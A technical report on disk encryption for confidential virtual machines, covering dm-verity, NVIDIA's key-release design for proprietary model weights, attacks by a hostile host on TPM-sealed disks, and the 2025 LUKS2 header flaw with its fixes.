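Here P_j is the original block, C_j is the encrypted block, E is AES encryption under the disk's key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. T_j is a secret value that depends on the sector number and the block's position j, so identical blocks in different places are encrypted differently.

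The encrypted sector is the same length as the original, which leaves no room for a check value, and every possible ciphertext block C_j decrypts to some plaintext. If the host changes one bit of C_j, that block decrypts to 16 unpredictable bytes. The other 255 blocks of a 4,096-byte sector are unaffected, and the VM gets no error. The host can't choose the new bytes, so it can't simply write a program onto the disk. But a host that knows the layout of a standard Debian installation could corrupt a particular file. It could also restore an older encrypted version of a single block.

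With dm-integrity and a secret key, the VM rejects a sector that the host has altered or moved. Wilke and Scopelliti describe this as optional in their paper but include it in the encrypted workflow in their slides. An owner who uses it can conclude that somebody with the key wrote each sector, but not that the sector is current. dm-integrity also doesn't stop the host from attaching its own disk, because the host can compute valid check values under its own key.

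dm-verity over the decrypted disk goes further. The owner builds the hash tree before encrypting the image, as Modelwrap does for private weights, and puts the root hash on the measured command line. Disks 1 and 2 now have different root hashes and therefore different launch measurements, so a user can tell them apart without being able to read either. An auditor with access to the unencrypted image could tell users which measurement belongs to the server that deletes prompts.

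This makes the root read-only again, and every change to it changes the measurement. These restrictions remove one of the main reasons to choose the encrypted workflow for an operating system, but they matter much less for model weights.

### NVIDIA's design for proprietary weights

NVIDIA's reference architecture *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, applies key release to AI models. It is for a company that wants to run its model on a customer's servers, close to the customer's data, without letting the customer copy the weights.

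The model's provider builds the VM image and encrypts the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider places the keys and the rules for releasing them in a key management service on the customer's premises. When the VM starts, a verifier sends it a random number and receives evidence from the processor, the GPUs and the VM's software. If this evidence matches the provider's policy, the key service sends the model key over a secure channel. The inference server reads the weights in protected memory before accepting requests.

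The provider decides when the service may release a key, even though the service may run in the customer's building. The provider therefore depends on the service being secure against its local administrators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design doesn't cover, along with side channels and physical attacks. Excluding physical attacks is a problem when the customer owns the machines, because the customer then has physical access to them.

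#### What the measurement has to cover

NVIDIA says that changing the kernel, the initramfs, the drivers or the inference server changes the measurements, and therefore which keys the VM receives. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test that the VM gets no key if its disk image differs from the approved build. NVIDIA's architecture thus requires the evidence to cover the software on the disk, which SNPGuard's encrypted workflow does not.

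A builder has to arrange for attestation to cover the kernel and the disk. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives a sample QEMU command for SEV-SNP that attaches the VM image as an ordinary disk and doesn't turn on QEMU's table of kernel hashes. With that command alone, the launch measurement would cover the firmware and the processor state, but not the kernel or the disk. The builder would need another mechanism to cover those, such as a virtual TPM that measures a UKI containing the disk's root hash.

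This matters because the inference server handles the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that a model's owner must be able to confirm that the program reading the weights is authorised, and to audit where it sends them. A measurement of the firmware alone would meet neither requirement.

#### What happens on an update

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* treats updates to the software and to the model differently:

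| Update | What changes | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Host or virtual firmware, hypervisor, drivers | The evidence, the support status or the GPU's behaviour | Check compatibility and update the expected values before releasing keys |
| VM image, initramfs, attestation program or services | The VM's measured state | Record the new measurements, approve them and preserve the values for a rollback |
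| Weights or model key | The weights' digest, the key's identifier or the release policy | Register the new details and retire old keys as the provider's policy requires |

Keeping the old values makes it easier to recover from a bad update. But if the policy still accepts them, it has the same weakness as a dstack contract that still lists flawed versions. It would be safer to keep the old values on file and approve them again only when needed.

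The last row shows the difference between binding a key and binding contents. If the weights are outside the VM image, the provider can replace them without changing the VM's measurement. This isn't a problem for the provider, which knows which weights it encrypted. But the customer can't tell from the measurement which model is answering unless the measured software also identifies the weights, as it does with Modelwrap.

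### The cost of waiting for a key

In SNPGuard, the owner has to run a command every time the VM starts. That is fine for a demonstration, but a VM that crashes at night would stay down until the owner ran the command again. Production systems give this job to a server that is always on, and every VM then depends on that server.

According to IONOS's *Attest a Confidential VM*, the VM must be able to reach the server from the initramfs, before any private network is available, and it can't finish booting if the connection fails. The customer also has to run the server somewhere else, because IONOS would control the release of keys if it ran the server. In NVIDIA's design, the VM also can't get its key when the key service is down. If a power cut stopped both the key service and the VMs, an operator would have to restore the key service before any of the VMs could start, so the key service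 must not need a key from one of those VMs.

If an administrator installs a new kernel and restarts before registering its measurement, the server refuses the key. IONOS's program lets a running VM that has already passed attestation submit its new boot files in advance. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the running VM might be able to get a malicious kernel approved for the next start.

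This lets the owner decide at every start whether to release the key. If the owner discovers a flaw in one version, they can remove its measurement, and no VM with that version will receive the key again. But VMs that are already running keep the key in memory until someone stops them.

The README of IONOS's program describes an optional offline mode. After the first successful attestation, the VM adds a second way to unlock its disk, with a key that depends on the particular AMD chip and the launch measurement. Later starts on that chip need no network unless the boot files change, but the owner can no longer block an old version just by changing the server's policy. Sealing the disk key to a virtual TPM similarly avoids waiting for the network.

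A proposal for systemd, All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, would keep the key server but remove the need to encrypt the disk before uploading it. The VM would encrypt its own root disk on the first boot with a random key, which the server would store and release on later boots after attestation. However, the host has the unencrypted image before the first boot and could change it. Encrypting the image would preserve any changes, so the VM would first have to verify the contents, for instance with dm-verity.

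## Disks sealed to a virtual TPM: Red Hat's 2026 analysis

An owner who doesn't want to run a key server can seal the disk key to the VM's virtual TPM, which means the TPM releases the key only when chosen PCRs hold the expected values. The VM can then unlock its disk at every start without waiting for a person or a network connection.

In May 2026 Red Hat published an analysis by its engineer Vitaly Kuznetsov of how a hostile host could attack disks sealed to a virtual TPM. Two of the attacks don't require breaking any cryptography. The host can give the VM a disk that the host encrypted with a key it knows. It can also start its own copy of the customer's operating system and use that copy to get the real key from the TPM.

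### From the volume key to automatic unlocking

With systemd's tools, sealing and unlocking go roughly like this:

1. LUKS encrypts the disk with a random volume key.
2. The setup tool, systemd-cryptenroll, generates another random secret and wraps the volume key so that this secret can unlock it.
3. The tool seals the secret with the TPM's storage root key, a key pair whose private half never leaves the TPM. It attaches a policy that says which PCR values the TPM must find.
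4. It stores the result, the sealed object, in the LUKS2 header on the disk.
5. At the next start, once the boot stages have extended the PCRs, the initramfs reads the sealed object from the header and passes it to the TPM.
6. The TPM compares its PCRs with the policy. If they match, it returns the secret, and the initramfs uses that to recover the volume key and unlock the disk.

The host can read the sealed object but can't open it without the private half of the storage root key. On Azure, the storage root key is a 2048-bit RSA key, which nobody can break in practice today, although Red Hat warns that quantum computers might make this possible.

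A policy can require exact PCR values or accept any values signed with a particular key. Exact values make updates awkward because a new kernel changes the PCRs. Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, describes tools that predict the new values and update the policy before the restart. If the prediction is wrong, someone has to enter a recovery password. Signed values avoid this because the operating system's maker can include them in each new UKI.

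### Virtual TPMs with and without saved state

Sealing works only if the TPM still has the same storage root key after a restart, so something outside the VM has to save the TPM's state. The owner then has to trust whatever saves it, because a host that could read the state could open every sealed object.

*Linux on a Confidential VM in a cloud* (Kuznetsov, 2024) lists virtual TPMs from Azure, Amazon and Google that keep their state. Microsoft claims that Azure isolates this state from the host, but software inside the VM can't verify the claim. Kuznetsov found no explicit guarantee of confidentiality for the Amazon and Google TPMs on SEV-SNP machines, and concluded that they are unsuitable for an owner who needs isolation from the host.

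The alternative is a stateless TPM, which starts afresh at every boot. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues built one that runs inside the confidential VM (*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, 2023). The TPM puts a hash of its new public identity key into the SEV-SNP attestation report, which lets a verifier trace the TPM's signatures back to AMD's hardware. The owner doesn't have to trust the cloud provider, but the TPM's keys disappear when the VM stops, and anything sealed with them can no longer be unsealed.

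| Virtual TPM | Whom or what the owner has to trust | Can it unlock a disk after a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| A program on the host | The host | Yes |
| State saved by the provider but isolated from the host | The provider's isolation, and the service that restores the state | Yes |
| Stateless, inside the confidential VM | The processor's maker and the TPM program | Only if an attestation server supplies a key at each start |

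The last arrangement brings back the key server that sealing was meant to avoid.

systemd 261 added another kind, a software TPM that the operating system itself runs. Help Net Security's *The systemd 261 release brings a software TPM, new OS installer* (2026) describes it as a substitute for machines without TPM hardware. It saves its state on the boot partition, under a key derived from a firmware variable. It looks unsuitable for a confidential VM, because a host that stores the firmware's variables could presumably derive the same key.

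Red Hat's analysis assumes that the TPM keeps its state and that the attacker doesn't know its secrets. But the host can still start its own operating system with the VM's TPM attached, and both attacks depend on that system being able to use the TPM as freely as the customer's can.

### A disk whose key the attacker already knows

Sealing a secret takes only the public half of a TPM's storage root key. Since version 255, systemd has let users seal a disk key using only that public key, without access to the TPM. According to Red Hat, its Linux distribution needs this on Azure, where Microsoft's infrastructure encrypts the root disk before the VM first starts.

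A hostile host can do the same. It can learn the public key by starting its own operating system with the VM's TPM. It then encrypts a copy of the public image the customer chose, seals the volume key to the TPM, keeps a copy of that key and gives the VM the encrypted disk.

The VM starts normally. The boot files are genuine, so the PCRs match the policy and the disk unlocks. The customer then stores data on an encrypted disk that the host can read at any time. Authenticated encryption wouldn't prevent this either.

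Re-encrypting the disk under a new random key would shut the host out only if the host had not modified the image. The host could have added a backdoor before encrypting the image, and re-encryption would preserve the backdoor.

A successful unlock therefore confirms that someone sealed the key for this TPM, but not who sealed it. Red Hat suggests that a trusted service that encrypts disks in advance sign a statement containing a value derived from the volume key and possibly facts about the source image. The statement can be stored on the host's disk because the host can't forge the signature. Sinha (2026) adds in *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud* that getting the key from a remote attestation service can reduce the risk.

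### Another copy of the same public image

The host can also try to obtain the key to a disk that the customer encrypted properly. It already has the encrypted data and the sealed object, and needs only the right PCR values for the TPM to release the secret.

Many customers start from a public image in a cloud marketplace. A malicious host can take the same image, set up its own login credentials, and start it with the customer's TPM. If the policy covers only PCR4, PCR7 or both, the PCRs match, so the host can log in and have the TPM unseal the customer's key.

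PCR4, PCR7 and PCR11 can't distinguish the two systems because they record what the image's builder supplied and don't cover the root disk, which holds the user accounts and passwords. This also makes them convenient for sealing, because their values can be calculated in advance, as the UAPI Group points out a policy requires. But if the image is public, everyone who starts it gets the same values.

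| Register | What it records | Does it tell copies of one image apart? |
|---|---|---|
| PCR4 | Boot programs, including the UKI | No |
| PCR7 | Secure Boot state and certificates | No, if the settings are the same |
| PCR11 | Parts of the UKI, then the phases of the boot | No, but it tells boot phases apart |
| PCR12 | Command lines from outside the UKI, credentials, configuration extensions | No, because the host can copy those files |
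| PCR13 | System extensions for the initramfs | No, for the same reason |
| PCR14 | Extra signing keys that the machine's owner has approved | No |
| PCR15 | A value derived from the root disk's volume key, among other things | Yes, if systemd measures that key |

### Barriers between boot phases

PCR11 can still block this attack, because its value changes as the boot proceeds. systemd extends it with a fixed word at each milestone. If P0 is the value after the UKI has been measured and H is the hash function, then:

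P1 = H(P0 ‖ H("enter-initrd"))

P2 = H(P1 ‖ H("leave-initrd"))

The boot process extends PCR11 with two more words, "sysinit" and "ready", before anyone can log in. PCR11 equals P1 only while the initramfs is running. If the policy requires P1, an attacker who logs in later can't get the key, because PCR11 can't return to P1 without a restart. The attacker would have to control the initramfs, and Red Hat sets out several conditions for preventing that.

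The image must use a UKI. In the traditional layout, the initramfs is a separate file that PCR4, PCR7 and PCR11 don't cover, so the host could replace it with one that leaks the key.

The initramfs must also have no emergency console. Red Hat's *CVE 2025 4382* describes a similar flaw in the bootloader GRUB. When GRUB unlocked a disk automatically with a TPM, an attacker who had damaged the filesystem could force GRUB into rescue mode with the disk already decrypted and the key still in memory. The advisory assumes physical access to the machine, but a VM's host can damage the VM's disk just as easily.

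PCR4 and PCR7 have no barrier between the initramfs and the running system. Red Hat mentions a proposal to add one to PCR7. systemd 261 adds a new measurement, the word "os-separator", to PCR7 and many other registers, but it separates the firmware's measurements from those of the operating system. The initramfs is already part of the operating system, so the new measurement doesn't stop this attack. It also changes the value of every register it is added to, so a disk sealed to the old PCR7 value might not unlock automatically after the upgrade.

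#### Extensions to the initramfs

With Secure Boot on, a UKI should load only signed extensions to its initramfs. However, shim, a small bootloader that many distributions use, lets a machine's owner approve additional signing keys. An attacker could try to approve their own key this way and sign an extension that runs while PCR11 equals P1. Red Hat therefore advises adding PCR12, PCR13 and PCR14 to the policy.

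Red Hat's article assigns system extensions to PCR12 and configuration extensions to PCR13. systemd's manual and the UAPI Group's registry have them the other way round, and the article appears to have swapped them. This doesn't matter to an owner who includes both registers. But an owner who chose only PCR12 to keep foreign programs out of the initramfs would be checking the wrong register. (PCR12 is still worth including, as it records the kind of outside command line that undermined Amazon's attestable images.)

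PCR4 is not a safe substitute for PCR13 because it may not reflect system extensions. Red Hat writes that extensions don't affect PCR4. The systemd manual is inconsistent. According to one sentence, system extensions are measured into PCR4, but the summary table lists only PCR9 and PCR13 for them.

Before version 261, systemd recorded some additions to a UKI, including extra initramfs files and the chosen profile, in the TPM but not in Intel TDX's runtime registers. A verifier who checked only those registers could have missed a change to the initramfs.

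### PCR15 and the identity of the root disk

When systemd unlocks a volume, it can extend PCR15 with the value

m = HMAC(V, S)

where V is the volume key and S is a text that includes the volume's name and identifier. HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. Anyone who knows V can compute m, but m doesn't reveal V.

The measurement is most useful for data disks that the VM opens after its root disk. The owner can seal those disks' keys to the PCR15 value that the genuine root disk produces. If the host starts the VM from another root disk, PCR15 has a different value and the TPM doesn't release the keys. An old copy of the genuine root disk would produce the same value, so the TPM would still release them.

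PCR15 can't identify the root disk before the TPM releases that disk's key, because systemd needs the volume key to compute m.

Red Hat's article says that systemd-pcrfs measures the volume key, but according to systemd's documentation, systemd-cryptsetup does. The systemd-pcrfs service records a filesystem's type, labels and identifiers, which a host can probably copy from the public image. PCR15 also contains the machine ID, which Red Hat warns an attacker can copy too. An owner who turned on only systemd-pcrfs would therefore have a PCR15 value that an attacker could reproduce.

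Measuring the volume key is optional. In *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, a report to Fedora's developers, errorteapot (2026) objects that systemd-cryptenroll lets users include PCR15 in a policy without warning them that nothing is measured into it by default. Under that default, a policy that includes PCR15 is less strict than it appears.

### A substitute root disk

Planas describes a related attack on ordinary Linux machines that unlock their disks with a TPM. The attacker replaces the encrypted root disk with their own encrypted disk, which has the same identifier. The TPM's secret doesn't open that disk, so the initramfs prompts for a password, and the attacker enters it. The attacker's operating system then starts while the PCRs still match the policy, so it can request the real disk's key from the TPM.

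On a confidential VM the initramfs shouldn't accept a password at all, since the host controls the console. But removing the prompt isn't enough, because a disk that the host has encrypted in advance and sealed to the TPM opens without one. The defences that remain all have a cost:

| Defence | Why it works | Drawback on a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Require a PIN as well as the TPM | The attacker doesn't know the PIN | Someone has to supply the PIN at every start |
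| Seal the key to PCR11's value in the initramfs | The TPM no longer releases the key once the initramfs has finished | The initramfs has to keep the attacker out |
| Require PCR15 to be zero, and measure every volume that opens | Opening the attacker's disk changes PCR15 | The running system can't use the same policy later |
| Compare PCR15 with an expected value and stop the boot if it differs | The attacker's operating system never starts | The expected value has to be somewhere the host can't change it |

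openSUSE rejected the zero rule because its update tool needs another secret under the same policy while the system is running. It chose to compare PCR15 with an expected value just before the initramfs hands over control. The order in which volumes open affects that value, and three volumes can open in six different orders, so openSUSE also had to fix the order.

Its tool signs the expected value but keeps the public key beside it on the unencrypted boot partition, so Planas admits that the signature adds little. The signature would add nothing against a hostile host, which could replace the value, the signature and the public key together. A confidential VM would need the public key inside its measured UKI.

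Poettering (2025), in *Is tpm2-measure-pcr really an additional security?*, argues that PCR15 is meant to identify the local system after the disk is unlocked, so that an owner can bind credentials and configuration files to it, and was never meant to guard the unlocking itself. Poettering recommends using the boot phases to protect the disk key. This seems better for an unattended VM, because the phase words are the same for everyone and the operator doesn't have to keep a separate expected value for each disk.

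The phases don't identify the disk, so to determine which root disk the VM opened, a remote verifier still has to check PCR15 against a value from a trustworthy source.

systemd has begun to record more about this in additional registers, which it builds from the TPM's storage because ordinary PCRs are scarce. One records which LUKS key slot opened a volume and whether the secret came from a TPM, a password or another device. A verifier could use it to notice that a disk had opened with a password, but not that the host had sealed its own disk to the TPM. Another records the root hash of each dm-verity image that systemd opens, which could bring images opened after boot under attestation.

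Software with access to the TPM can delete these registers and recreate them. According to systemd's *NEWS* (2026), the draft of version 262 allows the first write only from the initramfs, so a program can't erase the record and write a false one later in the boot.

### Evidence of where a key was created

A VM that encrypts its own disk at first boot does not need to rely on a service that encrypts disks in advance. But the host could give it a disk that is already encrypted, and the VM might treat this as an ordinary restart. A verifier would then need evidence that the volume key came from the VM and not from the host.

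In their talk, Esposito and Kuznetsov mentioned a planned systemd feature as a partial measure to ensure that a new volume doesn't change between its creation and first use. systemd now has an option that sets the expected hash of the volume key and rejects any volume whose key has a different hash. This works when the same boot creates and opens the volume. On later boots, the expected hash has to come from somewhere the host can't change, and a public image can't contain it because every VM should have its own key.

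Kuznetsov has proposed a more general solution to systemd's developers, in which systemd-repart, the tool that creates encrypted partitions, would preserve evidence of the environment it ran in. According to Red Hat, the evidence must prove that a confidential VM generated the key and that nobody, including the owner, could interact with the system at the time. Anyone who could log in could choose a key they already knew and still obtain valid evidence.

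The boot phases could supply part of this proof. For example, the TPM could sign its PCR values together with a hash of the new volume key while PCR11 still equalled P1. A verifier would then know that the approved initramfs was running when the TPM signed that hash. If the initramfs always generates its keys at random and allows no logins, the host can't know the key.

That wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the original image, so Sinha wants the evidence to also include a measurement of the source image. A dm-verity root hash would be a natural choice.

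This was still a proposal in June 2026, when Sinha presented it at a conference in Mumbai and said that no ready-made solution existed. Sinha also pointed to a proposed systemd-repart option related to getting the key from an attestation service. As of 10 August 2026, the draft release notes for systemd 262 listed neither feature.

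## The 2025 LUKS2 header flaw in confidential VMs

On 30 October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed that in eight confidential computing systems, a host could alter the header of a LUKS2 volume so that the VM opened it without an error and then wrote its secrets there unencrypted (*Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs*). A VM has to open its disk whether the key comes from a key server or a virtual TPM, and these systems took a successful opening as proof that the disk was encrypted with that key.

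Attestation did not detect this. The VM ran the approved software and received the right key, but it took its encryption settings from a disk that the host controlled.

### What the header contains

A LUKS2 volume starts with a header, and the encrypted data follows. Brož (2022), in *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification*, divides the header into a short binary part, a part with settings in the text format JSON, and an area for wrapped keys. The settings include:

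- **Keyslots.** Each describes one wrapped copy of the volume key: where it is, how to turn a passphrase into the key that unwraps it, and which cipher to use.
- **Segments.** These are the areas that hold the user's data, with the cipher for each. A normal volume has one.
- **Digests.** A digest is a salted hash of the volume key, for checking that a passphrase has produced the right key.
- **Tokens.** These are optional notes on where to get a passphrase.

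Leaving out a step that spreads the wrapped key over a larger area, a VM opens a volume like this:

k = KDF(passphrase, salt)

V = D_keyslot(k, wrapped key)

H(V, digest salt) must equal the stored digest

data = D_segment(V, encrypted sector)

KDF is a deliberately slow function that derives a key from a passphrase, V is the volume key, and H is the digest function. D_keyslot and D_segment denote decryption with the two ciphers named in the header. Even a VM with the right passphrase therefore relies on the disk's header to specify how to use the passphrase.

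The header has a checksum, normally SHA-256, but computing it requires no secret, so anyone who changes the header can also update the checksum. Brož says the checksum protects only against random damage, and that an attacker with access to the device can change the encryption parameters or replace the whole header.

### An unencrypted keyslot or an unencrypted segment

LUKS2 allows a null cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. People sometimes use this cipher to create an empty container that they will encrypt later, according to the 2.8.1 release notes of cryptsetup, the standard tool for LUKS volumes. Trail of Bits described two ways for a host to misuse the cipher.

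In the keyslot variant, the header specifies the null cipher for the keyslot, so every passphrase yields whatever volume key V the keyslot contains. The host chooses a volume key, puts it in the keyslot and supplies a matching digest, without knowing any of the VM's secrets. The data cipher can even be ordinary AES-XTS, because the host knows the key, so checking only the data cipher would not detect this attack.

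In the segment variant, the host keeps a genuine keyslot but specifies the null cipher for the data. The VM unwraps the real volume key with its passphrase, the digest matches, and the VM reads and writes unencrypted data.

| | Keyslot variant | Segment variant |
|---|---|---|
| Which passphrase opens the volume? | Any | Only the real one |
| What does the host need first? | Nothing secret | A header from a disk formatted with the VM's passphrase |
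| How does the VM store new data? | In clear, or under a key the host knows | In clear |
| Does cryptsetup 2.8.1 stop it? | Yes, unless the passphrase is empty | No |

The host can easily meet the segment variant's condition because it stores the VM's disk and can copy the header after first use.

After swapping the header, the host can read whatever the VM writes to the disk. Neither variant reveals data the VM wrote earlier under its real key, because the host still doesn't have that key. Trail of Bits's statement that an attacker could extract all the confidential data stored on the disk is therefore true only of data written after the swap. The host can also put its own files on the volume, and the VM will read them as if they were its own. For a service that loads its configuration from the disk, this could be as serious as the loss of secrecy.

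### Eight systems and a ninth product

The disclosure lists seven patched systems. The eighth in Trail of Bits' count appears to be Confidential Containers, which had no patch because its developers said the affected code was not in production use and persistent storage was still in development.

| System | Repair | Fixed version, where the advisory gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Flashbots' tdx-init | Authenticates the header | |
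| Fortanix Salmiac | Authenticates the header | |
| Constellation | Validates the header's fields | 2.24.0 |
| dstack | Validates the header's fields | 0.5.4 |
| Oasis ROFL | Validates the header's fields | |
| Cosmian VM | Validates the header's fields | |
| Secret Network | Validates the header's fields | |
| Confidential Containers | None at the time of disclosure | |
| Contrast (not in the disclosure's list) | cryptsetup 2.8.1, then a checked header and integrity protection | 1.12.1 and 1.13.0 |

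Edgeless Systems, the company behind Constellation, also makes Contrast, which has its own advisory (reproduced in Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used*). When Contrast found a LUKS volume on a disk, it proceeded as if its VM had encrypted the disk earlier and then restarted. It tried to open the volume and, if that worked, treated it as protected. A host could therefore supply a forged volume on the first start.

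In dstack, the affected volume was the encrypted data disk that a VM opens after receiving its keys. CIRCL's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-59054* (2025), mentions the exposure of WireGuard keys, which protect network connections, and rates the severity 8.5 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) rates Constellation's flaw 8.3. The ratings differ only because dstack's assumes an attacker with no special privileges, while Constellation's assumes high privileges. In both cases the attacker is a host that can write to the disk, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which flaw was worse.

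Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### The dates

Trail of Bits' timeline starts on 8 October 2025, but other records contradict it:

| Event | Date in the disclosure | Dates in other records |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits finds the problem during a security review | 8 October | |
| It tells Cosmian | 12 October | |
| It tells Flashbots | 14 October | |
| It tells cryptsetup's maintainers and Oasis | 15 October | |
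| It tells Edgeless, dstack, Confidential Containers, Fortanix and Secret Network | 18 October | Constellation's patch: 28 August; dstack's public record: 12 September |
| cryptsetup 2.8.1 comes out | 19 October | Debian's package: 19 August; Fedora's: 20 August |
| Trail of Bits publishes | 30 October | |

The package dates come from Moulin (2025), in *cryptsetup Debian release 2:2.8.1-1*, and from Fedora's *cryptsetup-2.8.1-1.fc43* (2025). Edgeless Systems' *disk-mapper* dates the Constellation patch.

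The most likely explanation is that someone wrote October instead of August in every pre-publication entry. Moving those entries back two months puts the cryptsetup release on the same day as Debian's package and removes every conflict. With the earlier dates, the projects would have had 10 or 11 weeks to prepare instead of about two. dstack's record, which describes the null-cipher problem plainly, would also have been public almost seven weeks before the coordinated disclosure.

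### Copying the header before checking it

If the VM checks the header on the host's disk and cryptsetup then reads it from there again, the check is useless, because the host could return a good header the first time and a forged one the second. Hashing a disk only once is insufficient for the same reason.

The VM therefore has to copy the header into protected memory, check that copy, and use it to open the disk. cryptsetup supports this through its detached-header mode, which reads the header from a separate file and only the data from the disk. Trail of Bits calls this mode critical for every fix.

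Constellation's advisory, in GCVE's *Constellation has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions* (2025), describes this sequence. The VM also has to save legitimate header changes, such as a new passphrase, because the in-memory copy disappears at shutdown. Constellation's code writes them back to the disk, and the VM treats the header as untrusted again at the next start.

Tinfoil's Modelwrap avoids the problem for dm-verity by ignoring the on-disk settings. A LUKS2 header is harder to do without because it also holds the wrapped key.

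### Authenticating, validating or measuring

#### Authenticating the header

Trail of Bits recommends a message authentication code (MAC) where possible. This is a check value that depends on a secret key:

t = MAC(K, header)

The VM computes t when it creates the volume. At every later start, it recomputes t and compares the result with the stored value. The host can store t because it can't compute a new one without K. K has to come from a source the host can't read, such as the secret the VM receives after attestation.

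Because the VM rejects every change to the header, nobody has to work out which changes are dangerous. The VM can also check the raw bytes before complicated software interprets them. However, volumes that predate the repair have no check value. If the software accepted those volumes for compatibility, the host could delete the value and present a forged volume as an old one. The MAC check also passes for an older header paired with its original check value.

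#### Validating the fields

For systems with existing disks, Trail of Bits suggests accepting only headers whose settings are on a short list. Its sample program requires exactly one keyslot and one segment, AES-XTS for both, a particular passphrase function, and no tokens.

This stops both variants. With a real cipher on the keyslot, the host can't wrap a key it chose without the VM's passphrase. If the host fills the keyslot with random bytes, it doesn't know the key they decrypt to, so it can't supply the right digest. With a real cipher on the segment as well, the VM encrypts its data under a key the host doesn't have.

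The list of what a header may contain has to suit the application. Constellation stores its own token in the header, so Weiße's *cryptsetup*, the code for Constellation's fix, allows tokens. But it requires specific values for many other fields, including the sector size and the digest function, and rejects any header with a field it doesn't recognise.

A list of permitted header values is much safer than a list of forbidden ones. Before Intel released TDX, three researchers at the University of Lübeck had warned cryptsetup's maintainers that a hostile cloud host could alter the unsigned header (Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth, in *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation*). In their attack, the host made the kernel use a software version of AES instead of the processor's built-in one. The data still decrypted correctly, but the software version leaked information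 through the processor's cache, from which the host could recover the volume key, exposing old data as well as new. Software would reject such a header if it required the exact standard cipher name, but not if it only refused null ciphers.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2021-4122, involved re-encryption, the LUKS2 feature for changing a volume's key while the volume is in use. An attacker could alter the header so that cryptsetup silently decrypted the disk as part of an automatic recovery. The maintainers fixed this by adding a digest over the re-encryption settings. According to Openwall (2022), they also added a build option that disables LUKS2 re-encryption, and cryptsetup built with it won't open a volume with re-encryption in progress. Disabling re-encryption looks sensible for a VM image that never changes its volume keys.

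#### Measuring the header

The VM can instead record the header's settings in a runtime register before it asks for the disk key. A key server, or a TPM with a policy that covers the register, then releases the key only for approved settings. Trail of Bits suggests leaving the salts and digests out of this record, since they differ on every disk, so that a verifier can know the expected register value in advance.

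This method lets an owner tighten the rules on the key server without building a new image. But on SEV-SNP it requires a virtual TPM, and somebody has to check the measured value. The measurement also doesn't identify the disk, since every volume with the same settings produces the same value.

For a new system that creates its own volumes, the MAC seems the best choice. Five of the seven patched systems use validation instead, perhaps because they had to keep opening users' existing disks.

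### Was this a flaw in LUKS?

cryptsetup's maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS is not intended to provide integrity in this setting, and that null ciphers are important for backward compatibility. They made one change, in version 2.8.1: a non-empty passphrase no longer opens a volume whose keyslot uses the null cipher. Null ciphers for the data remained valid in that version.

Their position makes sense for the laptops and servers LUKS was designed for. An attacker who can rewrite the header of a laptop's disk can often also replace the bootloader and record the passphrase, so protecting the header alone would achieve little. In a confidential VM, the measurement protects the boot files, so the header is one of the few inputs the host can still forge. The developers who moved LUKS2 into this setting were responsible for checking that its assumptions still held.

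The answer is less convincing when judged by what LUKS2 promises. The primary goal in its specification is to keep user data secret. Brož warns that an attacker can change the encryption parameters, but describes the consequences as loss of access or corrupted data. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a forged header might break a volume but would not make the VM write its secrets unencrypted.

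The maintainers had also dealt with the keyslot problem before, in the older LUKS1 format, where any password opened a volume that used the null cipher. After a 2015 security bulletin from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, cryptsetup 1.6.8 accepted only an empty password for such volumes. The maintainers wrote in the release notes that LUKS provided only confidentiality and that a properly configured system should add integrity protection, but that it was better not to allow the situation. Cryptsetup did not add the equivalent check for LUKS2 until version 2.8.1.

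The same reasoning would favour refusing null data ciphers unless the caller explicitly asks for them, which would still let people create empty containers. This restriction wouldn't replace a header check, though. Edgeless warns in Contrast's advisory that a host might still trigger re-encryption or select a weak cipher, which is why Contrast did more than adopt the new cryptsetup version.

cryptsetup has had several releases since, the latest stable one being cryptsetup 2.8.8, from September 2026. The release notes for cryptsetup 2.8.7, from July, mention no change to null data ciphers. They do describe stricter checks on the length of volume keys, because two keys of different lengths could produce the same digest. The maintainers say that this doesn't threaten secrecy, but that LUKS will eventually need a better digest, which will make the format incompatible with older software.

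### Why verifiers have to reject old images

Publishing a patched image doesn't protect anyone whose verifier still accepts the unpatched one, because the host can start the unpatched image and have it write its secrets to a forged volume. Trail of Bits therefore tells everyone who checks attestation reports to reject unpatched versions.

That is a simple policy change on a key server, but a key sealed to a virtual TPM is harder to withdraw. The host may have kept a copy of the old header with its sealed object, and the TPM would still unseal that object for the old image if the object's policy was tied to the old register values.

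Updating also doesn't protect secrets that a VM has already written in plaintext. The launch measurement doesn't cover the header, so an old attestation report can't show whether the VM opened a forged volume. An operator who ran an affected version on an untrusted host and stored network or signing keys on the disk would be wise to replace those keys.

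## Making a verified image writable: memory, scratch disks and swap

The VMs with the header flaw opened encrypted volumes because they needed somewhere to write. Every running server produces logs, caches and temporary files, but dm-verity makes the verified image read-only. A builder can keep this data in protected memory or on an encrypted disk, whose key can be lost at the next restart or kept for later ones. An encrypted disk offers far more space than protected memory but weaker protection.

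### Files in protected memory

Linux can keep files in memory with a filesystem called tmpfs. SNPGuard copies whole directories into memory at boot, but an overlay avoids copying anything in advance. An overlay combines a read-only lower layer, here the dm-verity disk, with a writable upper layer, here a tmpfs, and programs see the two as one directory tree. When a program opens a file, the kernel chooses like this:

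1. If the upper layer has a file at that path, the program gets that file.
2. If the upper layer marks the path as deleted, the program finds nothing.
3. Otherwise, the program gets the file from the lower layer.

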